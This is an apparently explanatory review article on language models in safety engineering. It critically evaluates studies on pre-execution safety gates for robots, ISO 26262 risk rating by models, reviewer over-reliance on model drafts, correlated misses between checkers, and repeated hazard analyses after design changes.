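Some robots now take instructions in plain language, so each new instruction needs its own hazard analysis. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which checks each instruction before the robot acts.

A model looks for hazards in the task, in the surroundings and in the information it has about the person the robot is serving. For each, it considers physical harm, psychological harm, the robot's limits and later consequences, such as an object left where someone could trip over it. The software then matches each hazard to a template written by people and uses a fixed rule to decide what to do with the command. It rejects the command when a severe hazard can't be prevented, consults a person when an important fact is missing or no template fits, and otherwise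 lets the robot go ahead under conditions that it keeps checking.

Obi and colleagues tested their method on 230 invented commands that experts had labelled safe, unsafe or ambiguous. SELP and RoboGuard, two existing systems that check commands against safety constraints, can't ask questions.

| System | Safe commands allowed | Unsafe commands allowed | Ambiguous commands referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
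| SafeGate | 93% | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-4o alone | 52% | 0% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12% | 0% | 72% |
| SELP | 86% | 26% | – |
| RoboGuard | 75% | 39% | – |

SafeGate's results in the first two columns are impressive when taken together. The test included 100 unsafe commands, so the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3%, at least for commands like these.

SafeGate's handling of ambiguous commands is much less convincing. One example is a command to bring a bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom that doesn't specify the bottle's contents. The right response to every ambiguous command was a clarifying question. SafeGate produced one in about 13 of 46 cases, whereas GPT-4o, the model inside it, did so in about 42 when used alone. The added structure made the robot more useful but less likely to request missing information.

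The fixed rule also can't make up for a hazard that the model misses, because the rule allows commands by default. In a simulated home, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous commands it received, but the test included no safe commands, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored the same.

These results measure agreement with human labels. The researchers also wrote the first set of hazard templates themselves, so a household with unfamiliar hazards would be a better test.

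### Rating the risk

Much better reference data exist for cars. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 cases from industrial hazard analyses that certified safety engineers had worked out in workshops. All concern the same fault, a car that accelerates or applies torque when it shouldn't, but they differ in the road, the weather, the speeds and who else is nearby.

Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, engineers rate each case for exposure (how often the situation arises), severity and controllability (how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm). If all three ratings are above zero, the standard's table is equivalent to adding them. A total of 10 gives level D, which has the strictest requirements, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough.

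In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 m ahead of a car that is already slowing down at 40 km/h. The engineers and the model agreed on exposure and severity but not on controllability:

Engineers: 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, level B

Model: 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, level D

The engineers rated the collision as easy for the driver to avoid. That seems reasonable, since a driver who reacts within a second and brakes firmly can normally stop from 40 km/h in about 20 m.

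Wu and colleagues ran the test on nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They scored the final levels with macro-F1, which gives rare levels as much weight as common ones and equals 1 when every answer is right. The best score was 0.26. They also wrote a few simple rules, such as giving every case with a pedestrian or cyclist the highest severity. These rules scored higher than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on controllability, and higher than five on the final level.

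When asked to write out their reasoning first, the models dismissed as QM 41% of the cases that the engineers had rated A, B or C, up from 15% without it. These errors remove safety requirements, whereas overstating a risk costs the manufacturer money. Accuracy alone can hide the increase in these errors. One model's accuracy rose from 24% to 53% with written reasoning, probably because QM is so common in the data that choosing it more often makes more answers correct.

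Wu and colleagues say the models were better at describing hazards than at rating them, but their scores only partly support this. The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly, which is easy when the input already lists the other road users. For the chain of events that leads to harm, the best score was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The engineers' reference text may partly explain this low score, since in one example it includes a downhill road that isn't in the printed scenario.

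The engineers' ratings are also fallible. Two reviewers agreed on about 90% of them, but they were checking an existing analysis. Teams that start from scratch agree much less, as the hospital and ammonia studies showed. Even so, a model that does worse than a few lines of rules can't yet replace someone who knows how cars and drivers behave. Newer models may do better, and a company can test them cheaply on cases its own engineers have already rated.

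### Reviewers who stop looking

Most of these tools rely on an engineer to correct the model's draft. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that the draft makes correction harder. Reviewers spend their time checking the hazards it lists, think in its categories, and doubt any hazard they thought of themselves if the draft omits it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also cut the time for the whole analysis.

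Siddique illustrates this with a person who would find 85% of the hazards alone and a model that finds 65%. Suppose the draft reduces the person's ability to find further hazards to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 17% of normal, and the schedule shrinks to 60%. Together they find

0.65 + 0.35 × (0.17 × 0.6 × 0.85) = 68%

which is well below what the person would have found alone. If the person finishes a list first and the model then looks for gaps, the same kind of calculation gives 90%.

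Siddique made up these inputs for illustration and calls for experiments to measure them. Siddique also writes that the model would have to find at least 74% of the hazards for the first arrangement to do no harm, but this is an arithmetic slip, and the formula gives 84%.

A field experiment with 758 consultants, cited by Siddique, makes the effect believable. Help from AI reduced their performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The reviewers who approved a satellite scenario for an aircraft's brakes may be an example of the same effect in hazard analysis.

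*Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams* (2026) compared how well a language model, people, and the two together identified risks to software projects, such as delays, rather than safety hazards. The model alone caught 36.4% of the risks (4), people alone 78.6% (11) and the two together 86.7% (13). These figures imply totals of 11, 14 and 15, so the three conditions didn't involve the same set of risks. People alone missed three risks and people with the model missed two, a difference far too small to show that the model helped. The people who worked with the model also had explicit instructions to look for risks it had missed, which may be the most useful part of the arrangement.

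### Shared blind spots

A second checker helps only if it finds hazards that the first one misses. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates that if a person misses 20% of hazards and a model misses 30%, both miss 6% (0.2 × 0.3). This assumes that their misses are independent. If the model misses everything the person misses, both miss 20%, the same as the person alone.

Different models can miss the same hazard. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, Iqbal (2026) gave five models from different companies readings from several safety sensors. The models almost always noticed when one sensor was over its limit. When several readings were high but each was still below its own limit, none of the models gave the precautionary warning that Iqbal's standard called for, so a vote among them would not have corrected the error.

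Mixing models is better than asking one to check itself. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical advice, found that teams of models from different companies did better than models from a single company that reviewed their own work. The gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer.

### Repeating the analysis after a change

Language models have their clearest advantage over human teams when an analysis has to be repeated. Tetteh and colleagues spent only tens of dollars in model fees on all their experiments, and their tool can show what changed between two saved analyses. A human team might need weeks to go through several hundred entries again, and would probably be less careful after several repetitions.

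But a model's answers also vary between runs on the same design. When Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse itself three times, Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 253 unsafe commands, with a standard deviation of 17. A comparison of analyses from before and after a software update will therefore mix real differences with random ones. Analysing the old design several times first would show how much of the difference could be due to chance.

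Researchers have hardly tested this use. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on language models in safety engineering and finds that most analyse a fixed description of a system. The models quickly produced useful suggestions but missed rare hazards and repeated themselves.

For medical devices, Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose storing every hazard with its evidence, its assumptions and the name of the requirement it depends on. If a manufacturer changes the alarm software of an infusion pump, a tool could then find the affected entries and suggest new wording for an engineer to approve. They have not yet tested this, but it should work well for anything the manufacturer has written down. If nurses on a busy ward have learned to silence that alarm and come back later, the tool can't take this into account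 until someone has asked them and recorded the answer.
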